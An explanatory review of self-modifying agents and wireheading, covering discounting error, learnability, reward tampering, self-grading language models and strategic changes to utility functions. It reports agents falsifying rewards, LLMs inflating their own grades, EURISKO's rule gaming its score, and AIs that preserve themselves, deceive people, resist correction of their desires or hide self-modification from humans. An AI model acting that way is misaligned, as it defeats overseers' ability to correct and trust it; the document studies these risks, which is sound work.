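The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start can therefore accept a plan that loses ε/γᵗ⁻¹ later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum value is 100. If ε is 1, the limits are:

| Step | Largest possible expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2.7 |
| 201 | 7.5 |
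| 301 | 20.4 |
| 401 | 55.7 |
| 460 onwards | 100 |

An agent can come close to this limit. Suppose it earns 1 at every step for 459 steps, then switches to a policy that earns nothing from then on. Valued from the start, this plan loses 0.99 out of 100, which is within the 1% tolerance. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same tolerance, total loss becomes possible by step 45.

An agent that cannot change itself and stays within ε of the best result in every situation never has this problem. The self-modifying agent met that standard at the start, but its later policies may not.

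Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on when its utility function is applied. The same function shows that the agent has lost almost nothing when applied at the start, but everything when applied at step 460. Tětek and colleagues consider this serious if designers care about the long run and added discounting only because planning far ahead is too hard.

Errors in what the agent knows or wants don't grow in this way. If it optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. The agent judges changes by this slightly wrong utility function, and any change that affected its behaviour would be for the worse by that measure, so the error stays at its original size. The loss from errors in its beliefs or its discount factor also has a limit that stays constant over time.

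A constant limit on the loss may still be high. With a discount factor of 0.99 and beliefs that are wrong by up to one percentage point at every step, the formula gives a limit of 99.5 out of 100, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

Setting ε to zero gives the theorem on realistic agents, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only with probability 1, not for every sequence of observations. This should make no practical difference, because every finite sequence has a positive probability under the model.

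These results all describe worst cases, for an agent that can change itself in any way and that nobody corrects. They show that a small tolerance for error gives no long-term guarantee, but an ordinary imperfect agent may deteriorate much more slowly, or not at all.

### Changes that undermine learning

An agent can also keep its drives but lose the ability to learn how to satisfy them. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that accepts any change to itself that it can prove will immediately raise its utility, as measured on its limited data. Some changes enlarge the set of rules it can learn.

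In one example, the learner sorts numbers into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. It can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its measured utility. With ten different numbers as training data, a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit provides no evidence that the rule will work on the next number.

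The general result uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, it is the degree plus 1. A learner has a distribution-free guarantee if, with enough examples, it will probably get close to the best available rule wherever the data come from. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension.

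An agent that loses the guarantee may still succeed on the data it meets. The proof that learnability breaks down also assumes that the agent's utility directly rewards greater capacity. Without that reward, an agent with no limits on its changes may or may not cross the boundary.

An agent can reset a drive's weight without enlarging the set of rules it can learn. The risk arises when the agent uses an unchanged drive to approve other changes. For example, an agent that wants to predict accurately may keep extending that set because each extension improves its measured accuracy, and end up predicting new cases worse than before.

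Wang and colleagues propose two checks on every change. The change must reduce errors on separate validation data by more than a set margin, and the new rules must belong to a family of limited capacity chosen before anyone looked at those data. With high probability, every change that passes both checks reduces the true error rate.

But if the agent can also change the checks, it has a reason to weaken them whenever they block something that would raise its measured utility. To prevent this, someone must make the checks unalterable, enforce them from outside, or ensure that every change to them preserves the limit on capacity. The last option needs a further safeguard, which would itself need protecting, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

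## What stops an agent from making everything rewarding

If an agent can change its own drives and keeps any change that increases the reward it receives, its best change is to make every state as rewarding as possible. The hedonistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues does this. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid world where one tile lets the agent replace all its later rewards with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶, which is far larger than any other reward on the grid.

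### Turning up the reward or moving the set point

An agent that controls its reward sensitivity can raise it without limit, just as a greedy agent could keep doubling its weights. If the agent mostly meets punishments, it gains by lowering its sensitivity to zero, or below zero if negative values are allowed, which would turn the punishments into rewards.

An agent that is rewarded for meeting its needs can get the reward by moving its set point instead. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, reward is the fall in D, the body's distance from its set points. In the earlier example, an animal with a food deficit of 10 has a D of 100, and eating two units earns it 36. If the animal could make its current level the new set point, D would fall to 0 and it would earn 100 without eating. It could starve without registering a deficit if it kept lowering the set point as its body wasted away.

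How much reward an agent can get this way depends on which changes in D are rewarded. If every change counts, whatever the cause, then moving the set point away loses as much reward as moving it back gains, and without discounting the total can never exceed D's starting value of 100. If only changes in the body count, measured against the set point of the moment, the agent can put its set point ten units above its current level, eat two units for a reward of 36, put the set point ten units above the new level, and get 36 again, so it would keep eating forever.

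In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested the version with a limit. Simulated agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs (seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors) that grew over time and earned reward when relieved. The needs started with a combined drive of 0.75. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three to zero.

An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, however often it reset its needs. On each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal could earn at least 1.46. Agents with the reset could therefore still earn more by completing the task, but most failed to learn it. Only 2 of 80 training runs succeeded with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset and none succeeded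 with it.

The agents with the reset acted almost at random. Depending on the configuration, they used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, while random choice would give 14%. Metoyer therefore describes them as failing to learn the task, which is a weaker claim than saying that they learned to pursue the reset. They may have failed because an agent whose needs are always near zero gets little reward for picking up the key or opening the door. But this doesn't explain why, in one configuration, agents with no needs at all solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the reset solved it in only 1 of 20. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success to 20 of 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3 of 20.

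An agent's preferences can also drift towards whatever it experiences most often. *Active inference* (2019) simulates an agent on a small frozen lake with a Frisbee to fetch and a hole to avoid. In one version, the agent started with no preferences and learned to seek whichever it encountered more often, the hole or the Frisbee. When the agent was also learning about the lake, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

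The paper counts both kinds of agent as successful, because its standard is whether an agent settles into consistent behaviour. The agent that seeks the hole fails every time by the game's score. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) extends this kind of preference learning to deep neural networks. It finds that exploration can become an agent's main behaviour if exploring satisfies its learned preferences.

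### Agents that can alter what they observe

An agent may be able to falsify the information its drives respond to without changing the drives themselves. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change anything it observes, including its reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If it isn't sure that the box exists, it has to weigh the odds. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real and r the average reward it expects without using it. Then, per step,

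value of using the box ≥ P × 1

value of not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects. This threshold is 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. A goal-seeking agent programs the box to show the goal achieved if that is quicker than achieving it. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly uses the box to show itself something easy to predict. Both have to hide the real world from themselves, whereas the reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward and still see everything else. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn anything new about the world from observations it programmed itself.

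The reward-seeking agent still has reason to protect its code if the world can alter it. Ring and Orseau analyse a simple case in which the agent either keeps its code or becomes a program that always sets its reward to 0. The agent can then receive the full reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so its best behaviour matches that of an agent that cares only about survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even the prospect of tampering with its reward later would give a capable agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now.

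Judging the future by present drives doesn't solve this problem if those drives respond to falsified observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues for defining utility over the agent's model of the world. An agent that cares about its health would then predict that a delusion box, which falsifies its observations, would leave its health unchanged. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate one would have simpler problems than wireheading. If it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, it might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. But an agent could know what a pistol is and still be wrong about which of its observations it can trust.

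### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models evaluate their own answers. If a model's grade for its answer is also its reward, the model can earn more by giving itself a higher grade. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that manipulating the reward is always better than doing the task under three conditions:

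- Manipulation always produces the maximum reward of 1.
- Every honest action earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1.
- The agent can manipulate the reward in every situation.

An agent that always manipulates its reward receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). An agent that acts honestly once, for a reward of r, and then takes the best available actions receives at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor γ, so even an agent that averages 0.9 by acting honestly gets more by manipulating its reward. This argument does not apply to Metoyer's agents, because a reset gave them only as much reward as the need that had built up.

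Africa and Ting tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They trained the models for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In Control, the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In Honest, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward.

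The models inflated their grades most on summaries. Under Selfgrade, the average grade was 0.92 higher than the average accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under Honest, the gap was 0.55, so separating the grade from the reward removed about two fifths of the inflation. The rest was overconfidence that occurred without any incentive. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest.

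Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.05 under Selfgrade, compared with 0.20 under Control. The reward in Selfgrade didn't depend on the answer, so Llama may have lacked a reason to improve rather than learned to neglect the task. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as two sources of reward, but accuracy wasn't rewarded in this condition, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

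The researchers also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for more capable models. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) looks for a score that an agent can calculate for itself but can't easily cheat. His agent chooses its own goals and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches one. If it chose goals by expected reward, it would keep choosing the nearest reachable one. Gershman proposes that it instead choose the goal with the highest expected prediction error, meaning the goal that should exceed the agent's current estimate by the most.

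Let V̂ be the agent's estimate of the value of its situation and V the true value. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ

The agent's score for a goal is the expected value of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …, which simplifies as follows:

1. The rewards in the sum add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and their expected value is V.
2. The estimates cancel in pairs. For example, δ₀ contains +γV̂₁ and γδ₁ contains −γV̂₁.
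3. Only −V̂₀ is left, because discounting shrinks the last estimate to nothing.

The score is therefore V − V̂, the true value minus the estimated value. The derivation assumes that the estimates stay fixed or change slowly while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose the agent makes every state give a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value is 10. If the agent's estimate starts at 0, the change scores 10 at first, but the score falls to 0 once the agent has learned to expect the reward. The agent then does better to look for a new goal. Gershman's agent can't raise the reward instead, because a goal always gives a reward of 1. An agent that also controlled its reward sensitivity could raise the reward to 2, which would make the true value 20 against an estimate of 10, and it could keep raising the reward after that.

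Gershman cites some evidence that people value surprise in this way. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. People also often prefer payments that increase over time, even if the total is lower. He has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm.

### Can the agent keep its expectations low?

An agent that stopped its estimate from rising would keep scoring 10 for the same reward. Gershman replies that slowing down learning also reduces the value that the agent obtains. To make this matter even after the agent has learned what to expect, he adds some weight α on value itself:

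score = αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

An agent that has learned its values correctly has V̂ = V and scores αV. An agent that keeps its estimate at 0 scores whatever value it obtains. The second agent therefore scores higher as long as it obtains more than α times as much value as the first. The table shows three cases with α = 0.5.

| Situation | Value with normal learning | Score | Value with the estimate held at 0 | Score |
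|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs its estimates to find the goal | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A separate system already knows the way | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Every state is rewarding | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Gershman's reply works in the first case, where the agent needs accurate estimates to act well. It fails when another part of the agent can guide its actions. It also fails when every state is rewarding, because the agent then has nothing to learn. With α = 0, a fully learned goal scores zero, so the agent benefits from keeping its estimate low whenever it can still obtain any value from that goal.

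An agent could also gain by learning quickly from bad surprises and slowly from good ones. Suppose it looks only one step ahead and expects a reward of 10. It sets its learning rate to 1 and arranges to get nothing once, which produces an error of −10 and lowers its expectation to 0. It then lowers its learning rate to 0.1 and collects a reward of 10 every time. The errors are now 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and their sum approaches 100 as its expectation returns to 10. If the learning rate were the same in both directions, the good and bad surprises would cancel out.

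### Planners that want something other than reward

These arguments mostly concern agents that aim to maximise their reward or some other internal score. Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent trained by reward need not have this aim. He describes a planner that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the ones it finds most desirable. A separate, simple process edits those desires, making whatever the planner was thinking about more desirable when something brings more reward than predicted, and less desirable when it brings less.

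The planner therefore comes to want things it was thinking about when it received unexpected rewards. Reward itself could be one of them, but Byrnes gives two reasons why it might not be. The editing process may give most of the credit to whatever came slightly before the surprise, which is too early for the reward signal. Other desires may also form first. For example, a child learns that candy is rewarding, and later learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so the process makes no further edits and the child doesn't start to want the brain signals.

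Byrnes expects that an agent might still develop a weak desire for reward alongside its other desires. He thinks most people are like this, since they want to feel good but also care about other things.

The second reason applies only while the reward is no larger than expected. Suppose candy brings its usual reward of 1, but a lever that acts directly on the reward signal brings 10. The first time the planner tries the lever, the reward is much larger than expected, so the editing process makes the lever more desirable. This may be how rats with electrodes in their brains came to press a lever compulsively. A planner that foresaw this change would have a reason to avoid the lever, because it would pursue its present desires less afterwards.

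The same foresight could also make the planner protect its desires from the editing process, and Byrnes expects this by default. Its designers could then not correct it through reward. Byrnes suggests that if the designers had good enough tools for understanding the planner's model of the world, they could find its idea of the editing process continuing undisturbed and make that idea extremely desirable. To discourage wireheading, they could also find its idea of the reward signal and fix the desirability of that idea at neutral.

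### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Why making everything rewarding doesn't help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scoring | Extra reward doesn't raise the score | The agent influences the scorer or exploits its mistakes |
| Current-preference evaluation | The agent would do less of what it wants now | The agent falsifies its observations or doesn't plan ahead |
| Prediction-error goals | Expected reward scores nothing | The agent controls its expectations or keeps raising the reward |
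| Hard limits on settings | The agent can raise reward only so far | The agent moves every setting to its limit |

Hard limits can prevent endless escalation but still distort an agent's choices. Suppose the agent that gives food a weight of 1 and novelty a weight of 0.5 can set each weight as high as 10. If it wants the largest total reward, it sets both to 10. Action A, with 3 units of food, is now worth 30, and action B, with 1 unit of food and 3 of novelty, is worth 40. The agent switches from A to B because both weights are at the limit, so it no longer values food more than novelty. Metoyer's experiments also show that a learning agent can fail at its task even when a limit makes tampering less rewarding than success.

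Current-preference evaluation prevents this switch because B is worth less than A under the original weights. It suits an agent that already has good drives and can foresee how a change would affect its behaviour. Prediction-error goals are more useful for an agent that needs to find new things to do, but they don't ensure that those things are worthwhile.

Outside scoring has had the most practical success, including with the agents that learned their own discount factors and intrinsic rewards. Gershman points out that researchers tie such systems to an objective measure of performance partly to stop them from giving every output the maximum reward. The drawback is that the agent doesn't choose its own ultimate aims.

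Everitt and colleagues describe a related design in which the agent has to learn the outside standard. It treats its user's intended reward function as a fact about the world, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible to learn which to collect. It would gain nothing by changing its own weights, because that wouldn't change what the user intended. However, it might go too far to get information, for example by forcibly interrogating the user. It can also draw the wrong conclusions if its designers misjudge how feedback relates to what the user wants.

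An outside score also has to stay outside the agent's control. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules and rated their worth on a scale up to 1,000. Lenat found that one rule reached 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture. The rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he added, so he eventually moved some code into a small protected section they could not modify.

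## When it pays an agent to change its own drives

An agent that judges changes by its current preferences has reason to keep its drives if changing them affects only its own later behaviour. But changing them can serve its current preferences if others can see what it wants and treat it differently as a result, or if it expects its preferences to shift on their own in a way it doesn't want.

### Drives that others can see

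*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the strategic argument back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed the value of decision rules as commitments. Robert Frank later argued that emotions can work as commitments too. For example, people may hesitate to cheat someone with a known temper, who would retaliate even if it left them worse off.

Suppose two sides have 10 to split. A proposer offers the responder a share x, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder starts out caring only about money but can give itself a dislike of ending up behind, with weight s. It then accepts only if

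x ≥ s × (10 − 2x)

where 10 − 2x is the proposer's advantage. The smallest share it accepts is therefore 10s/(1 + 2s). A proposer who knows s and wants only money offers exactly that. A proposer who can't see s has to guess, and in the last column it offers 2.

| s | Smallest acceptable share | Money received if s is visible | Money received if s is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
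| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A hidden dislike doesn't affect the offer, but it can make the responder refuse money it would otherwise have taken. If the proposer sees s with probability q, a responder with s = 2 expects 4q and one with s = 0 expects 2(1 − q), so the responder with the dislike expects more when q is above one third.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which such an AI would want to rewrite its utility function:

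- It expects the change to make it better off by its old utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not meet the second condition, so it would probably leave its utility function alone.

A weaker AI might want to make its promises credible. Suppose it promises Alice 3 for doing a task worth 10 to it. Once she has done the task, the AI would gain 3 by breaking its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. If the AI visibly gives itself a penalty of more than 3 for breaking its word, Alice agrees, and the AI gains 7 as measured by its original preferences.

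Complete honesty can be a disadvantage, though. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If they can't tell which it is, they only raid the surrounding fields. An AI that can't lie will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI that everyone knows might lie loses only 2.

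The advantage can also disappear when both sides use the same tactic. If two agents are splitting $100, one that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from someone with ordinary preferences, but two such agents bargaining with each other get nothing. A visible hatred of giving in to blackmail could deter blackmailers, but it is hard to define blackmail so that it excludes a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays.

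Changing its drives can benefit an agent by its old preferences but harm it by its new ones. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies. If it makes itself horrified by green paperclips and lets its enemies see this, they may make green paperclips to torment it. The AI would then suffer, but there would be more paperclips, as it originally wanted.

In all these cases, the agent would do at least as well by faking the change, so other agents will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might therefore make its code easier to inspect. It might also hide a program that later restores its old utility function. The changed AI would have to guard against such a program, because it would no longer want its old utility function back.

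A beneficial change can also lead an agent to accept a harmful one. Suppose the paperclip AI allies with an AI that wants thumbtacks, and both change their drives to value the two products equally. A third AI then threatens war unless they learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. War would leave 5 of each product, while giving in would mean 40 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half weight on each product, giving in scores 20 and war scores 5, so both give in. By the first AI's original preferences, giving in scores 0 and war scores 5.

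To avoid this, Miller and colleagues propose that the AI's first change should include a strong aversion to any later change that would be unacceptable under its original utility function. If the AI does the same with each later change, it will make only changes that are acceptable under all its past utility functions.

They conclude that an AI's goals would come to depend on its intelligence, because a smarter AI would understand more of these strategic advantages. This contradicts a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. They argue that AIs in an extremely competitive environment might give up nearly all their original goals. But this prediction holds only if many rivals have the same technology, there is no margin for error, and no agreement limits the competition.

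### When evolution favours a bias

Selection can produce strategically useful drives without any agent choosing them. Heifetz and colleagues study populations in which individuals act on their own preferences, but those with higher actual payoffs become more common. One of their examples could describe two firms that each choose how much to produce. Firm A makes x units, firm B makes y, and A's profit is

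(28 − 0.8y − x) × x

with the same formula for B, the other way round. If both maximise profit, each makes 10 units and earns 100. Now suppose A overestimates its profit per unit and therefore produces more. B cuts back if it knows about this bias, but still makes 10 if it doesn't.

| A's overestimate per unit | A's profit if B knows | A's profit if B doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
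| 1 | 101.7 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 103.8 | 96 |
| 8 | 99.8 | 84 |

A small bias barely lowers profit by itself, because profit changes little near its maximum. But B's reaction grows in proportion to the bias, so its effect outweighs that loss while the bias is small. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of it raises a player's actual payoff if the other player can see it. The amount may be negative, since a little spite lowers the payoff in games where a little altruism raises it. Their theorem covers games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and don't randomise.

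The same reasoning applies to hiring someone with different preferences. Firm A's owner could get the same benefit by hiring an overconfident manager while still wanting only profit.

A bias that helps one player may hurt everyone once it spreads. In this example, when selection acts on both firms, each ends up with an overestimate of about 3.6 and earns about 87 instead of 100. If each firm's output helped the other instead, the evolved biases would leave both better off.

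Heifetz and colleagues use a version of their example to show that selection can favour a bias even when players see each other's preferences with some random error. They also cite work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, among others, which found that maximising one's actual payoff is stable if preferences are completely hidden.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who changed their action alone would do worse, can become unstable if players even occasionally learn each other's true preferences. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is one example. It can become unstable because newcomers who cooperate when they recognise each other, and otherwise defect, do as well as everyone else with strangers and better among themselves. In *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, Pardo (2017) shows that if players instead receive an almost uninformative signal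 of each other's preferences, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable, however often they receive it.

### A future self with other preferences

The other party can also be the agent's future self. Suppose an agent gives full weight to a reward today and half weight to any later reward. It will have to choose between a reward of 10 on day 10 and a reward of 15 on day 11.

| Day of evaluation | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 11 | Preferred option |
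|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 on day 11 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 on day 10 |

On day 0 the agent wants to wait for the larger reward, but it can foresee that on day 10 it won't want to. It would therefore gain by removing its future impatience. By day 10 it will no longer want to make this change. Hibbard's proof that an agent keeps its policy doesn't rule out such a change, because the proof assumes a constant discount factor.

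The day-0 agent still prefers a reward today to a somewhat larger one tomorrow. Its ideal change would therefore keep the extra weight on day 0 and make it treat all later days equally, even when they arrive.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) proves that an agent avoids this conflict only if it discounts at a constant rate. Let w(t) be the weight on a reward t days away. On day 0, the weight of day t + 1 relative to day t is w(t + 1)/w(t). When day t arrives, the ratio is w(1)/w(0). These ratios match for every t only if each extra day multiplies the weight by the same number k, so that w(t) = kᵗ.

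A person can give extra weight to a particular date without being inconsistent. In Strotz's example, someone might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and the birthday stays just as important as it approaches. Inconsistency comes from weights that depend on how far away a date is.

People who don't foresee the conflict keep abandoning their plans, and Strotz calls them spendthrifts. Those who foresee it can limit their future options or set themselves a penalty. In the example, an immediate fine of 3 for taking the 10 would reduce its value to 7 on day 10, so the agent would wait. If no such commitment is available, the agent can plan around its future behaviour. It should accept a binding offer of 12 on day 11, worth 6 on day 0, because without one it will take the 10.

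An artificial agent might be able to change how it discounts future rewards. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, start with an agent that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It must choose between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the options are worth 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday, they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

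Their proposal replaces the weights as follows:

old weight = 1/(1 + t)

new weight = 1/(1 + t + m)

m is the number of days since the agent made the change. If it makes the change on Monday, m = 1 on Tuesday, and the options are again worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so the agent waits for the larger reward. Since t + m is the number of days from Monday to the reward, each date keeps the same weight as it approaches, as in Strotz's birthday example.

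Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not do this. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function, or it may dislike such changes. It may have an easier way to bind its future self, such as limiting what that self can do or know. It might also want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer stop it, or have something more urgent to do. Finally, relativity complicates counting days, because a copy sent on a very fast journey would experience less time than the original.

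### Investing in patience

The agent on day 0 wants to be patient later. In a model by Becker and Mulligan (1997), people make an effort to discount the future less, for example by spending time imagining future pleasures more vividly. Wealth, mortality, addictions and uncertainty affect how patient they become.

A simple version shows the mechanism. Let F be the happiness a person expects in the future and e the happiness they give up now to become more patient. Suppose the effort raises their discount factor from 0.5 to 1 − 1/(2(1 + e)), and they choose e to maximise

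discount factor × F − e

| Future happiness F | Best effort e | Resulting discount factor | Total with this effort | Total without effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 5 | 4 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.875 | 25 | 16 |

People with more to look forward to invest more in patience. A risk of death reduces that investment. Someone with a one-in-four chance of living to enjoy a future benefit of 32 has an expected benefit of 8, and therefore chooses an effort of 1 instead of 3.

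Becker and Mulligan say that most of the evidence they discuss on consumption, saving and inequality fits their theory. But a link between wealth and patience is hard to interpret, because patience may also make people richer by leading them to save more.

The gains in the table come from valuing the future by the new discount factor. By the old factor of 0.5, the person with F = 8 gets 4 − 1 = 3 after making the effort, less than the 4 they would get without it. This person resembles the hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, although here the effort required limits the change. But if people discount the future only because they fail to imagine it properly, the old factor may be the wrong standard, and effort would correct an error instead of changing what they want.

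### Choosing a worldview

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, allow both the old and the new preferences to count. In their theory, people choose worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview predicts how they would act under it, then evaluates the result as

(1 − λ) × its value under the new worldview + λ × its value under the current one

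The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures a person's inflexibility. At 0, they judge the future entirely by the worldview they would have then, and at 1, entirely by their current one.

Suppose that under an ambitious worldview, working late is worth 6 and going home is worth 2. Under a domestic worldview, working late is worth 1 and going home is worth 10. A fully ambitious person compares the two as follows:

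| λ | Stay ambitious and work late | Become domestic and go home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |

This person changes if λ is below 0.5 and stays ambitious if it is higher. People can also hold a mixture of the two worldviews. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in cases like this one, anyone who puts more than a certain weight on ambition becomes fully committed to it, and anyone who puts less becomes fully committed to the other worldview. With λ = 0.75, that weight is about 79%.

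People can change gradually when one worldview makes every option feel better, including options it ranks lower. Those who start far enough from that worldview soften their views in steps while behaving as before, and change their behaviour only at the end. If they can also choose how inflexible to be, those who aren't yet ready to change their behaviour choose to be as inflexible as possible, which slows their future changes. This is similar to the AI that protects its original goals against later changes.

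A temporary restriction can change preferences permanently. Suppose an employer bans overtime, and an ambitious person has λ = 0.75. During the ban, going home is worth 2 to them if they stay ambitious and 4 if they become domestic. With a discount factor of 0.9, an eight-period ban is long enough to make the domestic worldview the better choice. After adopting it, the person keeps going home even when the ban ends. A temporary tax or subsidy has the same effect if it is large enough to make everyone go home while it lasts.

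These results follow from assumptions about how people evaluate worldviews, so they don't show that people choose their tastes this way. A person who keeps going home after the ban might simply have formed a habit.

### Real changes and commitments

We can distinguish a change of preference from a way of carrying out existing preferences by checking whether the changed agent later does something its earlier preferences would oppose in the same situation. The responder who refuses 3 out of 10 does, because it originally cared only about money and would have accepted the offer. The agent that removes its future impatience on day 0 does not, because on day 10 it waits for the larger reward, as it wanted to on day 0.

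| Case | Later acts against its earlier preferences? | Preferences that justify the change |
|---|---|---|
| Visible dislike of a smaller share | Yes, if it receives a low offer | The earlier ones |
| Fine for taking a reward early | No | The earlier ones |
| Removal of future impatience | No | The earlier ones |
| Investment in patience | Yes, if it now saves more than it wanted to | The later ones |
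| New worldview | Yes, if it leads to different behaviour | Both, in proportions set by λ |

A real change in an agent's drives can therefore still serve its old aims, just as a strong drive for novelty would help the forager in the worm simulation eat more.

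## By whose preferences a change of drives should be judged

An agent's old and new preferences may both favour a change of drives, but they can also disagree about it. Suppose a traveller has a strong drive for novelty and a weak one for company, and can swap the two. If she keeps her drives, she will go on travelling. If she changes them, she will settle near her family. Her present self and the self she would become score the two lives differently:

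| Life | Present self's score | Changed self's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her drives and travel | 6 | 2 |
| Change her drives and settle | 3 | 8 |

She should keep her drives if she goes by her present self's scores, but change them if she goes by her changed self's. She could also score each life by the preferences she would have while living it. Travelling then gets 6 and settling gets 8, so she should change her drives.

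The theorem on realistic agents predicts that an agent that plans by its current preferences would keep its drives, but it doesn't show that a change of drives should be judged by those preferences. The question of which preferences to use arises only if preferences really change, and they don't in the economists' model of a rational addict.

### The 8 could be any number

Suppose the traveller could also make her new drives ten times as strong. Her changed self would score the two lives 20 and 80 and would still prefer to settle. Comparisons within either column of the table would have the same result, but the comparison between 6 and 8 would become one between 6 and 80. If her new drives were half as strong, it would be between 6 and 4, which favours keeping her current drives. Subtracting 3 from both of the changed self's scores would also favour keeping them, because the 8 would become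 5. Scoring each life by the self who lives it therefore requires a common scale, with the same unit and the same zero for both selves.

Economists usually measure how much someone wants an outcome by the risks they would take to get it. On a scale where the traveller's worst outcome scores 0 and her best scores 10, travelling for certain scores 6 if it is exactly as good to her as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. But the 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, and a self with drives ten times as strong would accept the same gambles.

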